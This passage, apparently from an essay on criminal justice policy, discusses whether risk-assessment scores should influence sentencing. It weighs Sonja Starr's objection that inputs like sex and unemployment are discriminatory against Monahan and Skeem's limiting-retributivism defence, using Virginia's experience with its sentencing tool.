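In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), the legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that courts should not give people longer sentences because of their sex, poverty or other traits they share with a statistical group. If an instrument includes sex, a man scores higher than an otherwise identical woman. If it includes employment, a person who has lost a job scores higher than one who committed the same crime but kept theirs. Starr considers this discrimination even when the forecast is accurate, so better validation would not answer her objection.

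John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem defend a limited use of risk in sentencing. In a passage that the Wisconsin court quoted, they accept that risk has no role in a sentence based only on blame, and that no one should get "more time than they morally deserve" because of their risk. Their position fits limiting retributivism, under which blame sets the range of acceptable sentences and a judge may consider risk within that range. If a burglary deserves between two and four years, a low scorer might get two and a high scorer four, but a judge could not use a score to justify five.

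The limit prevents the worst abuse, but it doesn't fully resolve Starr's objection. If two people commit the same burglary and one scores higher only because of unemployment, that person could spend two extra years in prison, for a total of four, and the sentence would still be within the deserved range. How much this matters depends on the width of the range. If the deserved range were only 24 to 27 months, a risk score could add at most three months.

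Monahan and Skeem's approach is easier to defend when the score relies on past crimes, for which people are at least partly responsible, and is used only to shorten sentences. Neither condition fully justifies it, because criminal records reflect police decisions as well as conduct, and in Virginia a recommendation meant only for leniency led to longer sentences for other defendants.

Courts may lose little by dropping the socioeconomic inputs that Starr finds most objectionable. Virginia removed them from its tool in a 2013 revision, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending. Judges were paying less attention to the scores by then, so the revision was not a strong test of how much those inputs matter. While the tool still counted unemployment, judges gave unemployed people sentences about 7% shorter than those of employed people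 with the same score and recommended sentence. They seem to have treated unemployment, like youth, as a reason for mercy, even though it raised the risk score.
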